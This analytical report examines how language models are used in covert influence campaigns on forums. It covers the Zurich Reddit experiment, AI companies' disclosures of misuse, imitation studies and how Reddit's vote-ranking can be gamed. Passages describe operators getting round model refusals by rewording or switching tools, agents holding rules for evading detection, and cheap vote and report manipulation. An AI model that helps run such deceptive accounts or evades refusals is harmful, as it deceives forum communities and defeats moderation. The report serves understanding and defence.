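The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but said the subject was important enough to justify it. Earlier experiments had relied on paid participants who knew they were in a study. The researchers argued that people behave differently when they are unaware of an attempt to persuade them, "just as they would be in the presence of bad actors". They also said that they had read every comment before posting it, and that the ethics committee had reviewed their approach and accepted that prior consent was impractical.

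The moderators answered that OpenAI had recently studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the subreddit's discussions, without experimenting on anyone who hadn't consented. But that method measures how persuasive testers find a reply and can't show whether the person who held the view would change their mind. The researchers therefore had a reasonable case for secrecy, but that didn't justify inventing a rape victim, since the commenters could have argued covertly without claiming to have suffered anything.

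Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, who called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab was more concerned about the forum, and asked whether it could still serve its purpose if members can no longer trust that they are talking to people.

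Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a ..." and announced formal legal demands against the university and the research team. Lee wrote that Reddit had not known about the work either and had banned all the accounts (404 Media, *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). A company spokesperson later told Research Live that Reddit had refined its automated detection as a result (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*).

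The university first told the moderators that the project had yielded important insights, that its risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. The lead researcher received a formal warning. Under pressure, the university said within days of the public disclosure that the researchers had decided not to publish, and that its ethics committee would review such studies more strictly and consult the communities first.

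The committee had approved the study with reservations. Swissinfo reported that the committee received it in April 2024 as one of four planned tests, and the only one with bots. The committee advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules, but the researchers did neither. A university spokeswoman told Ho that such assessments are recommendations and not legally binding. No one at the university was responsible for checking whether the researchers followed the advice.

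### A model that decides when to act

In the Zurich system, fixed software determined when each account would post, and the models wrote and ranked the text. A commercial operation that the AI company Anthropic exposed in April 2025 left more decisions to its model. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), the operator used the company's model Claude to run more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for paying clients in several countries. Each account had a persona with its own political leaning. When a real user posted something, the model chose, based on the persona, whether the account should like, share, comment on or ignore the post. The model also wrote the comments in a suitable language, wrote prompts for image generators and evaluated the resulting images.

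An account that answers every post on one subject looks like part of a campaign, so the option to ignore a post may help disguise an account as much as its comments do. Liking a few posts, skipping most and commenting now and then makes it look more like a person with opinions. Anthropic says the operation promoted moderate political views and aimed for long-term engagement instead of viral posts.

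Anthropic could see the instructions the operator sent to Claude, so its description of the method is strong evidence. Its evidence on the effects is weaker, because although the accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real users, a like counts as engagement, and nothing they posted went viral. Anthropic banned the operator. It thought the narratives resembled those of state campaigns but could not confirm a link to any state.

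No one has documented the same arrangement on a forum, though little in it depends on X or Facebook. An upvote can replace a like, and a forum thread gives the model more context to judge than a short post does. Sharing matters less on Reddit than voting. Building the surrounding software has also become easier. OpenAI's June 2026 report describes operators who asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. In most of the hacking operations in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), models carried out or coordinated the work.

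### How closely models imitate forum members

The Zurich researchers said that nobody on the forum suspected their accounts, but each comment was the best of 16 drafts and had passed a human check. Other researchers have tested models with less help, but they used models from 2025 or earlier, most of them much weaker than the best available now. Their results are therefore better evidence of the kinds of mistakes models make than of how often current models make them.

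Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025), in *The Collective Turing Test*, showed 203 people pairs of conversations under the same Reddit post, one real and one generated, and asked which was human. They chose wrongly 39% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The error rate was 34% for conversations generated by GPT-4o and 44% for those by Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model. The models had no personas, only a simple instruction to behave like Reddit users. Longer conversations were not reliably easier to judge. The participants who did best most often mentioned tone, such as a lack of sarcasm or humour, and many also noticed formal language, politeness and commenters who agreed with one another too much.

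Software can find differences that readers miss. Pagan and colleagues asked nine open-weight models to imitate particular users of X, Bluesky and r/politics in one-sentence replies. Even after the researchers tuned the prompts and selected the best outputs, a classifier distinguished the replies from human ones with 70–80% accuracy. Emotional tone was the most persistent difference. Describing the user's personality in the prompt did not help, and sometimes made the text easier to detect, while including a few samples of the user's writing helped a little. So a detailed biography may keep an account consistent without making it sound more human. The classifier was trained on labelled examples from the same models, which a moderator looking at one suspicious account doesn't have.

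In *Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?*, Ng and Carley (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 77,037 posts for 45,745 simulated X bots arguing over a fictional song contest. They compared these with real posts by people and bots. The simulated bots used almost no swear words or emotional language. They used "I" and other first-person words about twice as often as real users, and about four times as many hashtags. They also formed unnaturally neat clusters, because the simulation had told them to interact mainly with accounts like themselves.

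Better instructions narrowed some of these gaps. When the prompt included an example of an abusive post, abusive words rose from almost none to about 0.10 per post, within the range for real accounts. Negative words rose too, but only to about a third of the real level. Ng and Carley set the model to produce its most predictable output, which probably made the accounts more alike than a real operator's would be. Hashtags hardly matter on Reddit, but readers on most political forums would notice the lack of anger.

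The test that most closely resembles a forum argument used Reddit threads from the 2016 US presidential election. Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo (2025), in *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations*, took discussions from the main subreddits supporting Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, removed the last comment from each and asked GPT-4 to write a replacement. In some runs, they gave the model the real author's comments from the previous year. In others, they gave it an invented comment that marked the author as a strong supporter or opponent of the subreddit's candidate.

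The researchers found it hard to tell the generated comments from real ones by reading samples, though they did not formally test this with readers. When they converted the comments into numerical representations of meaning, the real and generated ones fell into clearly separate groups.

GPT-4 also produced fewer opposing comments than the real users it imitated. Of those users' past comments, 11% in the Clinton subreddit and 22% in the Trump subreddit opposed the candidate, but almost none of GPT-4's imitations did. Given an invented history of support, it wrote supportive comments more than half the time, but it wrote hostile comments less than 30% of the time when the invented history was hostile. GPT-4 also classified the comments as supportive or hostile, so any tendency to miss veiled criticism would affect these figures.

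An operator can get around this reluctance by explicitly telling the model to argue. Cirulli and colleagues gave the model a hostile past but did not tell it to object. The Zurich researchers told their models to change the poster's mind, and nearly all of the resulting comments disagreed with the poster about something.

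## How people and models divide the work

A language model can choose a thread, write a reply in character and pick the best of its own drafts. In the campaigns that AI companies exposed in 2025 and 2026, people still chose targets, managed accounts, paid staff and reported to clients. Some asked a model for comments and then posted them, while others gave a model standing instructions and supervised it. One Russian group also hired researchers who apparently did not know whom they were working for. A human agitator could also start a quarrel for model-run accounts to join, but that arrangement is hard to document on a forum.

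Most of the evidence comes from AI companies' own investigations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that a social media site usually notices a campaign once its posts are circulating, while an AI company may see the planning but can't follow the campaign once the posts go out. The published cases therefore describe prompts, work reports and job descriptions in detail, but often don't show how the text reached the accounts that posted it. They also miss campaigns that run entirely on downloaded models. Most of the reported activity was on X, Facebook, TikTok and Telegram, with occasional posts on Reddit, Substack and the comment sections of news sites.

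### Operators who prompt and post

In the simplest arrangement, one person prompts a model through a chat window. In Kenya, a single user asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 posts for X and told it to make them look like spontaneous comments from ordinary citizens. The user chose the topic, talking points and hashtags, and sometimes supplied finished drafts for the model to make more human. In several sessions the posts came with a button for copying the whole batch, which suggests that someone then pasted them elsewhere. The user also used this method for retail brands, with a link in every fifth post. Anthropic concluded that the model mainly added volume and an appearance of authenticity, since the user had already decided the political message.

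A marketing company in the Philippines divided the job into more steps. In June 2025, OpenAI described how the company's staff gave ChatGPT social media posts about Philippine politics and asked which themes would suit a reply. They then asked for large numbers of comments on each theme, typically ten words or fewer. Dozens of TikTok accounts posted the comments under videos on five channels the company had created, and other accounts posted them under news reports on Facebook. The staff also had ChatGPT write statistical analyses and sales pitches about the campaign, probably for a current client and future ones.

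Larger campaigns need someone to manage the operators. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes one that defended an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its users were in several countries, including Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay. Most wrote their prompts in Russian, but the user in Pakistan, who was connected to a for-hire business, wrote in English. All of them produced comments in Argentinian Spanish, and different users sometimes wrote different comments for the same post. Some of the comments appeared under articles on an Argentinian news site, where readers would have seen them much as they would on a forum.

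The user in Pakistan had been instructed to post 20 times a day from each fake account and report progress daily, and asked ChatGPT for help in doing so. Musser estimates that a propagandist writes 5 to 25 posts an hour, so one person writing by hand for eight hours could supply roughly 2 to 10 accounts at that quota. If working from a model's drafts makes the person six times faster and three in four drafts are usable, the range rises to between 9 and 45. Logging in, posting and replacing banned accounts would take additional time, and would become a larger part of the job as the writing gets quicker.

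The operators of a Chinese campaign that criticised American data centres tried to automate some of these chores. According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), they probably belonged to a social media team at a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. They asked for comments and cartoons, and for help extracting usernames, adding and removing links, and arranging data for spreadsheets. Their work reports covered backup accounts and ways to keep each account's activity separate so that platforms would not notice the coordination.

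Sometimes the generated posts only advertise material that people assembled in other ways. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. Operators in Russia used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the institute's articles and replies to real writers on Substack, usually inviting them to follow the institute. The articles did not come from ChatGPT. Of the 36 that OpenAI checked, 34 had been copied from elsewhere on the internet, some under the wrong author's name.

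Operators also use models for administrative work. A Chinese operation that OpenAI exposed in June 2025 used ChatGPT to draft a performance review with timelines, target platforms and account maintenance tasks, starting with instructions to log into each account and check that it worked. In a Russian operation exposed in October 2026, the users appear to have relied on ChatGPT mostly for reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). These reports are useful to investigators, but they are written to please a boss or a client, so any successes described in them need separate confirmation.

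### An agitator and a generated chorus

Suppose an employee of a headphone maker opens a thread accusing a rival of refusing to honour its warranty. The employee knows the product, can pick a moment when owners are already annoyed, and can answer the first sceptical replies. Accounts run by a model then add short anecdotes about broken headphones and unhelpful customer service. It makes sense for a person to write the opening post, which takes knowledge and some nerve, and for a model to write the supporting comments, most of which are interchangeable.

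The Chinese operation with the performance review used this layout without the human agitator, since ChatGPT wrote both the opening posts and the replies. A "main" account, often created for that single post, posted first, and other accounts replied. In one case the operators posted a video falsely accusing a Pakistani activist of appearing in a pornographic film, and generated 220 comments for it. TikTok displayed 199 comments under the video, so most of the visible discussion probably came from the operation.

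The same operation used an online forum when it attacked a Taiwanese game about resistance to the Chinese Communist Party. The operators generated dozens of critical comments in Chinese, then generated a long article claiming that the game had met with a widespread backlash and posted the article on the forum. The comments could serve as evidence for that claim. OpenAI also found a few of the operation's posts on Reddit, two of which were blocked or removed from their subreddits.

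The best example of deliberate provocation is on X. A user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". According to these reports, operators posted abusive replies to the dissident Hui Bo, provoked Hui into arguing back, and then filed thousands of complaints that Hui's answers broke X's rules. The operators also claimed to have created dozens of accounts resembling Hui's. OpenAI confirmed that X had restricted Hui's account and that lookalikes appeared in searches for it, but could not confirm that the complaints were filed or that they caused the restriction.

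An agitator could use the same method on a forum by goading a respected member into breaking a civility rule and having other accounts report the reply. The moderators would see a real offence and several apparently unconnected complaints. A person has an advantage in the goading, because it depends on noticing what a particular target can't ignore. But it is unclear whether people wrote the abuse aimed at Hui. The user claimed that 300 operators worked on such operations in one province and that their teams had experimented with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5.

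None of these cases clearly shows a human agitator working with accounts run by language models on a forum. Before language models, the Druking group did something similar in the comment sections of Korean news portals, where people wrote comments and software voted on them. The arrangement is plausible because each part has been documented somewhere, but nobody has shown how common it is on Reddit or hobby boards.

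### Models that work under supervision

An agent is a model connected to software that lets it carry out a series of steps without a new instruction for each one. In the service that Anthropic exposed in 2025, Claude decided when accounts should like, share or comment. The 2026 cases show more of the organisation that can surround such a system.

One operation promoted the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition movement in exile. The operation's members shared an agent called Viktor, which ran on Claude and had several workspaces, each with long-term memory files. Over time the members filled these files with banned words, approved sources, rules for managing accounts and ways to avoid detection. One member loaded the movement's founding doctrine for others to reuse. With this in memory, the agent could keep producing content without someone directing every session.

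People still approved the output. Anthropic found an approval committee and a formal review that passed from correctors to managers. At least four of the people involved worked for the official media of the movement's political wing. With the agent, they no longer had to repeat instructions or draft each text, but the political organisation above it looked much like an ordinary press office's.

The members also had the agent impersonate a real activist on Telegram. It read about 8,400 of the activist's posts to learn their style and then held live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, were unaware of the AI. A regular on a forum leaves behind a similar amount of public writing. An impostor would still need the regular's account or a believable excuse for a new one.

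Some operators use a language model to write ordinary software, which then runs their fake accounts. A technology company in Istanbul used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to build dashboards for about 1,000 fake accounts on X, aimed mainly at Malaysia. The software kept new accounts looking ordinary for a while before they took part in a campaign. People chose whom to promote and could set the total number of artificial views for each target, without having to operate the accounts one by one. Someone requested a million views for the Malaysian prime minister's account.

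Another Claude user kept a written doctrine inside a persona called Deadshot, which repeated the mission of dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide across hundreds of sessions. Anthropic linked this operation to officials of the United Arab Emirates. It included a network of some 300 fake influencer accounts, but the user also worked on testimony for the United Nations and on files about European politicians. Most of the labour saved was the kind a research office does, and only part of it involved posting.

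The most automated of Anthropic's cases involved the least conversation. One person in Bangladesh wrote a program that used Claude to generate 15 headlines, 3 invented news stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. Other software helped turn the results into videos and scheduled uploads a month ahead. The person rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid detection and produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories. This needed little supervision because the videos could be posted without replying to viewers, whereas a forum comment usually has to fit what somebody has just said and may get a reply within minutes.

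The Zurich experiment is still the nearest documented equivalent on forums, but a researcher approved each comment. The accounts' success is therefore weak evidence of how well they would have done without that final check.

### Staff who do not know whom they serve

A campaign can avoid inventing identities for most of its workers by hiring real people through a fake organization. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, exposed a Russian operation that it named Dark Clark after Mia Clark, the invented head of the Social Research Center. The center supposedly studied the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region, and the operators hired people in Latin America to do the research.

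Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, says that the operators used ChatGPT to write reports on wage scales and on whom to hire and fire. OpenAI concluded from these reports that the Russians probably controlled the centre rather than just observing it. The centre's employees appear to have worked in good faith, and they produced most of its original content. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, says that the operators also tricked schools into holding events that could serve as anti-Ukrainian propaganda.

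The deception let the operators divide the work. Local staff supplied research that could hold up if readers checked it, because much of it was real, while the operators made the forgeries themselves. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. An honest researcher might well have refused to write those, or asked who was paying.

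Staff who know the sponsor need a different kind of control. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking user had Claude write a radio station's employment contracts, which demanded loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". Claude also produced job descriptions, a scoring system for articles and a three-strike dismissal process. The user scored the employees' articles and asked Claude whom to keep. Claude was helping to manage the people who wrote the articles, which is nearly the reverse of the Kenyan arrangement.

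Some campaigns use the names or positions of people they do not employ. An Iranian operation invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles with about a dozen real outlets, whose editors gave the campaign an audience. The Burke Institute listed as affiliates at least three current or former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. None of them had heard of the institute, according to the council's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. A few real people in Israel may also have represented the institute at conferences, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

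These cases involved think tanks, schools and news outlets. None shows a campaign secretly employing established forum members, but that would not be difficult to arrange. The headphone maker could invent an independent listening club and pay hobbyists to post reviews, without telling them that it funded the club and picked reviewers who already liked the sound of its headphones. Each reviewer would post a sincere opinion from an account with years of history. A moderator who checked those accounts for signs of automation or false identity would find none.

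### Why operators still need people

Looking after accounts is tedious, and mistakes are expensive. According to the user with the status reports, platforms removed almost 200 of the accounts in a Chinese campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi within a few days. Operators have to notice such losses, find out what the accounts had in common and prepare replacements. Software already does part of this, as the Malaysian platform shows. The decision to sacrifice an account or keep it quiet for a month is harder to automate, but at the prices given earlier, many operators may skip it and buy more accounts.

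Local knowledge is a stronger reason to involve people. The operators of the campaign against Takaichi first spread a Japanese hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont", then apparently changed it to a more idiomatic form. An article on the Burke Institute's website called Germany's former "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light. A good model can prevent both mistakes if asked to, but people who live in a particular town or belong to an audio forum are more likely to know which grievance is dividing the town or which joke the forum's members got tired of last year.

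Timing depends on the same sort of knowledge. During anti-government protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the operators behind Dark Clark released a fake recording in which an employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny it. Whoever chose that story understood what would frighten people in the city that week. A network of about 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency published almost identical articles within three minutes of one another, which helped Anthropic recognise it as coordinated. Software can easily space out its posts, so this error need not last, but spacing them out does not help operators choose the right week for a story.

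A model also can't give a new account followers or a posting history. In a campaign linked to the Russian network Rybar, a model wrote seven posts for X from one prompt, and six accounts published one each. The most successful post received over 150,000 views and the least successful received 57. OpenAI attributed the difference mainly to the accounts' followers, since the first account had more than 600,000 and the second had 827. Followers matter less on a forum, where a stranger's post can rise through votes, but members of a small community still give a familiar account the benefit of the doubt.

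People also work around the models' refusals. In mid-October 2025, ChatGPT declined to help plan the campaign against Takaichi. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a report on what was clearly the same campaign, so the operators had evidently gone ahead by other means. Claude refused to name real people as militants for the user in the Central African Republic, who then turned to stories with anonymous sources. When Claude identified a document for the Malaysian platform as political defamation, the user negotiated milder wording and kept building the platform.

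In these exchanges a person recognised the refusal and got round it by changing the request or using another tool. Open-weight models weaken this reason for keeping people involved, since an operator can run one with most of its refusals removed. But the reason still applies to operators who prefer a commercial model because it writes better or is easier to use. The operators of the data-centre campaign used ChatGPT even though they had access to capable Chinese models, and ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory attacks on a dissident.

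Finally, the businesses and government offices that run campaigns also employ people to report to clients and answer to managers for the budget. The Citizen Lab's *BlackCore's Influence Operations for Hire* (2026) describes an Israeli company that trained government employees in Angola and launched an influence operation with them under supervision. The client was acquiring staff who could run campaigns, which a fully automated service would not have provided.

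### Whether people will drop out

Schroeder and colleagues warn about swarms of AI agents that each keep a memory and an identity from one conversation to the next. The agents plan, communicate with one another and adapt to readers' reactions with minimal human oversight. Older botnets typically rely on a central operator to give every account its orders, whereas agents in a swarm could pursue a shared aim and decide among themselves who should say what. A campaign could therefore add a thousand accounts without needing many more operators.

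There is a financial incentive for this development, because most of the cost of a checked comment goes to the person who checks it. Companies also appear to be trying to build such systems. Leaked documents suggest that the Chinese company GoLaxy has used generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025). In some of the cases from 2026, very small teams already produced a large output.

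| Campaign | People known to be involved | Accounts or output |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts in Kenya | One Claude user | Batches of 50 posts |
| Fake news videos in Bangladesh | One person | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | One Claude user | About 300 accounts |
| Shared agent of the Iranian exiles | At least four | Networks of Instagram accounts, a cloned Telegram account |
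| Chinese "cyber special operations" | 300 in one province, by the user's count | Thousands of accounts across all teams |

The smallest figures may be too low, because an AI company can count the people who use its model but not their colleagues who work without it. The Chinese figures come from reports that may be exaggerated. Even so, the table suggests that one person can now produce what used to take a team, and that a government with plenty of staff may add models without dismissing anyone. People chose the cause in all five campaigns, so none of them ran entirely on its own.

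Antoniuk quotes OpenAI's judgement that the Russian and Iranian operations of October 2026 "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. That is a fair description of Dark Clark, whose strength was its human staff. The judgement is weaker evidence of what is possible, because an operator who wanted a swarm would have good reason to run it on private machines, where OpenAI could not see it. In addition, the misuse that Anthropic reported in September involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than its most capable ones, except in one case unrelated to influence campaigns.

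Controlled tests avoid some of these blind spots. Anthropic tests whether its models can run an influence campaign as agents against simulated targets, and publishes the results in the system cards that accompany new models. In July 2026, it judged Claude Opus 5 to be well below the level of autonomous operation. In September, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored within the range Anthropic labels Tier 2, but Anthropic judged the result inconclusive. Newer models have come out since, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, so neither result shows the limit of what models can do now.

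The meaning of such a score depends on which version of the model was tested. A "helpful-only" version has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, so its score is a better measure of what the model can do. The released version may score badly because it refuses the task, so a low score is reassuring about that product but is weak evidence about the model's ability. An operator who has downloaded a model and has no refusals to overcome is closer to the helpful-only case. Simulated targets may also be easier or harder to fool than real forum members, and success against them does not show that the accounts would survive real moderators for months.

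The swarm thesis is therefore more convincing about replacing the people who write and post than about replacing the people who direct them. Models have taken over most of the writing in several campaigns, and software is taking over the posting. Choosing a target, judging a local quarrel and recruiting someone whom others trust have proved harder to automate, but a forum campaign needs few people for those jobs. If one agitator who knows an audio forum well can supervise 40 accounts, the forum's moderators will face much the same difficulty as they would if software ran the whole campaign.

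## How a few accounts are made to look like a crowd

On a forum with thousands of members, one agitator with 40 accounts can supply much of the activity that everyone else sees, because most members only read. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) cites a rule of thumb that 1% of users contribute new material, 9% edit or vote, and 90% only read. In the paper's Reddit data from 2013 and 2014, at least half of the posts ended with a score of 2 or less, and most comments never received a vote. Five or ten votes therefore stand out, and ranking software can move a post or comment that gets them near the top of the page.

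### Reddit's old "hot" formula

Reddit used to publish its source code, including the formula for its "hot" list of posts. For a post with more upvotes than downvotes, the score was

log10(upvotes − downvotes) + t / 45,000

where t is the time of posting, in seconds since a fixed moment in December 2005. The post with the highest score came first. The current time doesn't appear because a post's score did not fall with age, as Miller (2015) explains in *Deriving the Reddit Formula*. Newer posts simply started with higher scores and overtook it.

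The logarithm rises by 1 each time the net votes grow tenfold, from 0 for one net vote to 1 for ten and 2 for a hundred. Being posted 12.5 hours (45,000 seconds) later also added 1 point, so a post from 8 a.m. with ten net votes tied with a post from 8:30 p.m. that had only one. The first ten net votes therefore raised a post as much as the next ninety.

This made early votes count far more than late ones. Going from one net vote to two raised a post as much as being 3 hours and 46 minutes newer. If the headphone maker's ten accounts gave a new post its first ten votes, the post could rank level with single-vote posts half a day newer. Adding ten votes to a post that already had 1,000 raised it only as much as being about three minutes newer.

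Ten votes could lift a post above its rivals only where they also had few votes, since a post with 1,000 votes ranked as if it were 25 hours newer than one with ten. The boost was also temporary. *The window of virality on Reddit* (Olson, 2014) reports that most posts on Reddit's front page in 2014 were less than 12 hours old. Small communities did get some help in reaching the front page from an adjusted "hot" score, which kept busy communities from crowding out quieter ones, according to mitodl's *Sorting*, which documents the code.

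Downvotes could lower a post's rank more than upvotes could raise it. In the version of the code that Coderwall reproduces, a negative vote total made the time term negative, so a post with one net downvote ranked below every post with a net upvote, however old. Two downvotes could do this to a rival's new post that had a single point. The formula was later changed, and in Miller's 2015 version ten net downvotes lowered a post's rank as much as being 12.5 hours older would.

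Comments were sorted differently, in an order called "best". *A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job* (2019) explains that the software estimated the share of voters who liked a comment and ranked it by the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. This was meant to stop a comment with one or two lucky votes from coming first. By the standard calculation, a comment with ten upvotes and no downvotes scores 0.72, ahead of one with 60 upvotes and 20 downvotes, at 0.65. Ten fake accounts could therefore put their comment above one that 60 real people liked, but a single downvote from a genuine reader would cut its score to 0.62 and put it back in second place.

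### What is known of ranking now

These formulas are out of date, and Reddit now keeps its ranking methods secret. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) notes that platforms do so partly to prevent manipulation. Secrecy prevents an operator from working out how much ten votes will raise a post, but it also forces researchers to infer the rules from the results.

Chan, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, recorded the top 100 posts on r/popular, a feed drawn from most of Reddit, every two minutes from March 2022 to February 2023. In a sample of 10,000 posts, total comments and recent comments and votes best predicted how long a post stayed on the feed and whether it climbed. Comparisons between similar posts suggested that comments helped cause the climb. But the researchers did not assign comments at random, so something else, such as breaking news, could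 have increased a post's comments and raised its rank. The median score was over 13,000, far more than a few dozen accounts could supply.

In *Beyond the Front Page of the Internet*, published in December 2025, Reddit's chief executive Steve Huffman wrote that r/popular reflected the tastes of the most active users and that Reddit would show newcomers personalised feeds instead. One such feed uses machine learning to rank posts by each user's votes, subscriptions and comments, according to Social Media Today. An operator can no longer assume that everyone will see the same list, but fake votes may still influence a personalised feed if its ranking also depends on a post's popularity.

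*Inside the news.yc ranking formula* (2009) describes the code Hacker News published that year, which divided a post's votes by its age, gave age more weight, and ignored upvotes from suspected sockpuppets. Lemmy, an open-source alternative to Reddit, still publishes its formula, which uses a logarithm to keep popular posts from snowballing. As on the old Reddit, this gives the first few votes the most weight.

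### How votes attract votes

A vote can influence the next reader even if it doesn't move a post up the page. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested this in *Social Influence Bias* (2013), using a news site similar to Reddit. Their experiment ran for five months and covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. The researchers randomly gave each comment one upvote, one downvote or no vote.

The added upvote made later positive ratings 32% more likely and raised the final score by 25% on average, or about half a point, given the site's average score of 1.9. In *The Problem With Online Ratings*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, Aral writes that it also made comments 30% more likely to reach a score of 10. Readers were more likely to downvote comments with an added downvote, but an even larger number of upvotes cancelled the effect.

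The site listed comments by how recent they were, so the extra votes did not change a comment's position, and the effect came from readers seeing the score. On Reddit, votes can also change how many people see a post. Glenski and Weninger tested this with a program that voted at random on 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments. They recorded the scores four days later and subtracted their own vote from each.

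| Vote added by the program | Effect on posts | Effect on comments |
|---|---|---|
| One upvote | Average final score 11% higher | No significant change in the average |
| One downvote | Average final score 5% lower | Average final score 37% lower |

An upvoted post was also 24.6% more likely than an untouched one to reach a score of 2,000, though few posts got that far. A few very popular posts can distort these averages, but tests comparing whole distributions of scores also found differences. The added vote worked almost as well on posts after an hour as immediately, but an upvote added to a comment after an hour had no detectable effect.

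The damage from downvotes contradicts the 2013 result, most likely because readers can correct an unfair score only if they see the comment. Reddit showed only the top 200 comments in a thread by default, so in a long thread one downvote could push a new comment out of view. A campaign may therefore gain more from burying a critic's comment than from promoting its own.

Since 2013, Reddit has let moderators hide comment scores for a set time after posting. This should make users less likely to copy earlier votes, but the hidden votes still affect a comment's rank.

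Neither experiment shows what a real campaign can achieve with a block of votes. According to SiliconANGLE (2016), Tim Weninger said that three to five votes have a sizable effect, but the program gave each post only one. It also spread its votes at random, so the researchers were confident that Reddit counted them. Accounts that keep voting for the same products or opinions are easier to catch.

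### Campaigns staged as tests

A study by the consulting firm Thinkst, funded by Radio Free Asia, came closer to a real campaign. The researchers used fake accounts to vote on r/netsec, a computer security community with about 130,000 members, and r/worldnews, which had more than 6 million. VICE reports that they easily got posts onto the front page of r/netsec. They had less success on r/worldnews because too many other people were voting, but they could still lower posts' scores, in one case from 70 points to 30. The moderators of r/netsec identified only 20 of the 50 accounts used there.

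The difference between the two communities fits the old formula, since 50 accounts matter more where a post needs dozens of votes to succeed than where it needs thousands. Hobby boards are therefore easier targets than Reddit's biggest communities, although their regulars may notice strangers more quickly.

Others have bought votes to see what would happen. Two reporters spent just under $200 on fake Reddit accounts to vote for a news story they had invented and posted on r/UnitedKingdom, SiliconANGLE reports. A public relations firm paid $35 for upvotes on a link about its own campaign, hoping to reach the top of r/politics within a day, according to The Next Web (2017). Both attempts were cheap, but neither included matching posts without bought votes, so it is unclear how much the votes contributed to any success.

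### Reports and moderator posts

A member can also report a post to ask the moderators to remove it. Reddit does not tell moderators who filed a report, and a subreddit can set its automatic tools to remove any post that receives a certain number of reports. Five accounts run by one operator may then get a post removed before a moderator reads it. Such a rule is useful when all the moderators are asleep, but a campaign could also best exploit it then.

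Evidence that campaigns do this on forums is thin. The clearest claim still comes from the operators who targeted Hui Bo on X, and OpenAI could not confirm it.

Controlling a moderator's account would give an operator more influence over a thread than votes would. A moderator can delete critical replies and ban the people who wrote them, so that readers find a thread in which everyone seems to agree. An operator could become a moderator by patiently building up a carefully maintained persona and volunteering, or by starting a new subreddit, which takes minutes but has no readers at first.

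In 2025, Reddit announced that nobody may moderate more than five subreddits with over 100,000 monthly visitors (Harding, 2025, *Mods react as Reddit kicks some of them out again*). Reddit said that this affected 0.1% of active moderators and would encourage diverse perspectives. The limit would also reduce the damage one corrupt moderator could do, but an operator with several moderator accounts could stay within it unless Reddit linked the accounts. Most hobby communities are too small to count toward the limit.

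### Voices that answer one another

Accounts can vote to make a comment prominent, but they can also post replies to sceptics and personal stories, such as one about a broken headphone. Several accounts that tell different stories and respond to one another can create a synthetic consensus, the false impression that many independent people agree. This seems to attract readers' attention, whether or not it changes their minds. The Register (2014) describes a test on two mailing lists in which researchers posted pairs of messages and had puppet accounts reply to one message in each pair. The messages with replies drew hundreds more visits within two days. When the researchers added distracting messages, clicks fell.

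Marketers stage replies on Reddit too. Lofgren's *The Sleazy World of Reddit Marketing, Everything is Fake* describes how they surround a planted recommendation with supporting comments and add a few that suggest alternatives so that the discussion looks natural. A language model can word each comment differently and adapt it to what a real member has just said, which avoids the copying that gave away the paid posters on Sina.

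Generated comments may also improve a post's rank. On r/popular, the median post received 12 comments and 396 votes every ten minutes. A small model could write 12 replies for less than a cent, while 396 votes would cost about $8 at the price given earlier. This advantage is speculative for ordinary subreddits, because nobody outside Reddit knows how much comments affect rank there.

### A simulated campaign

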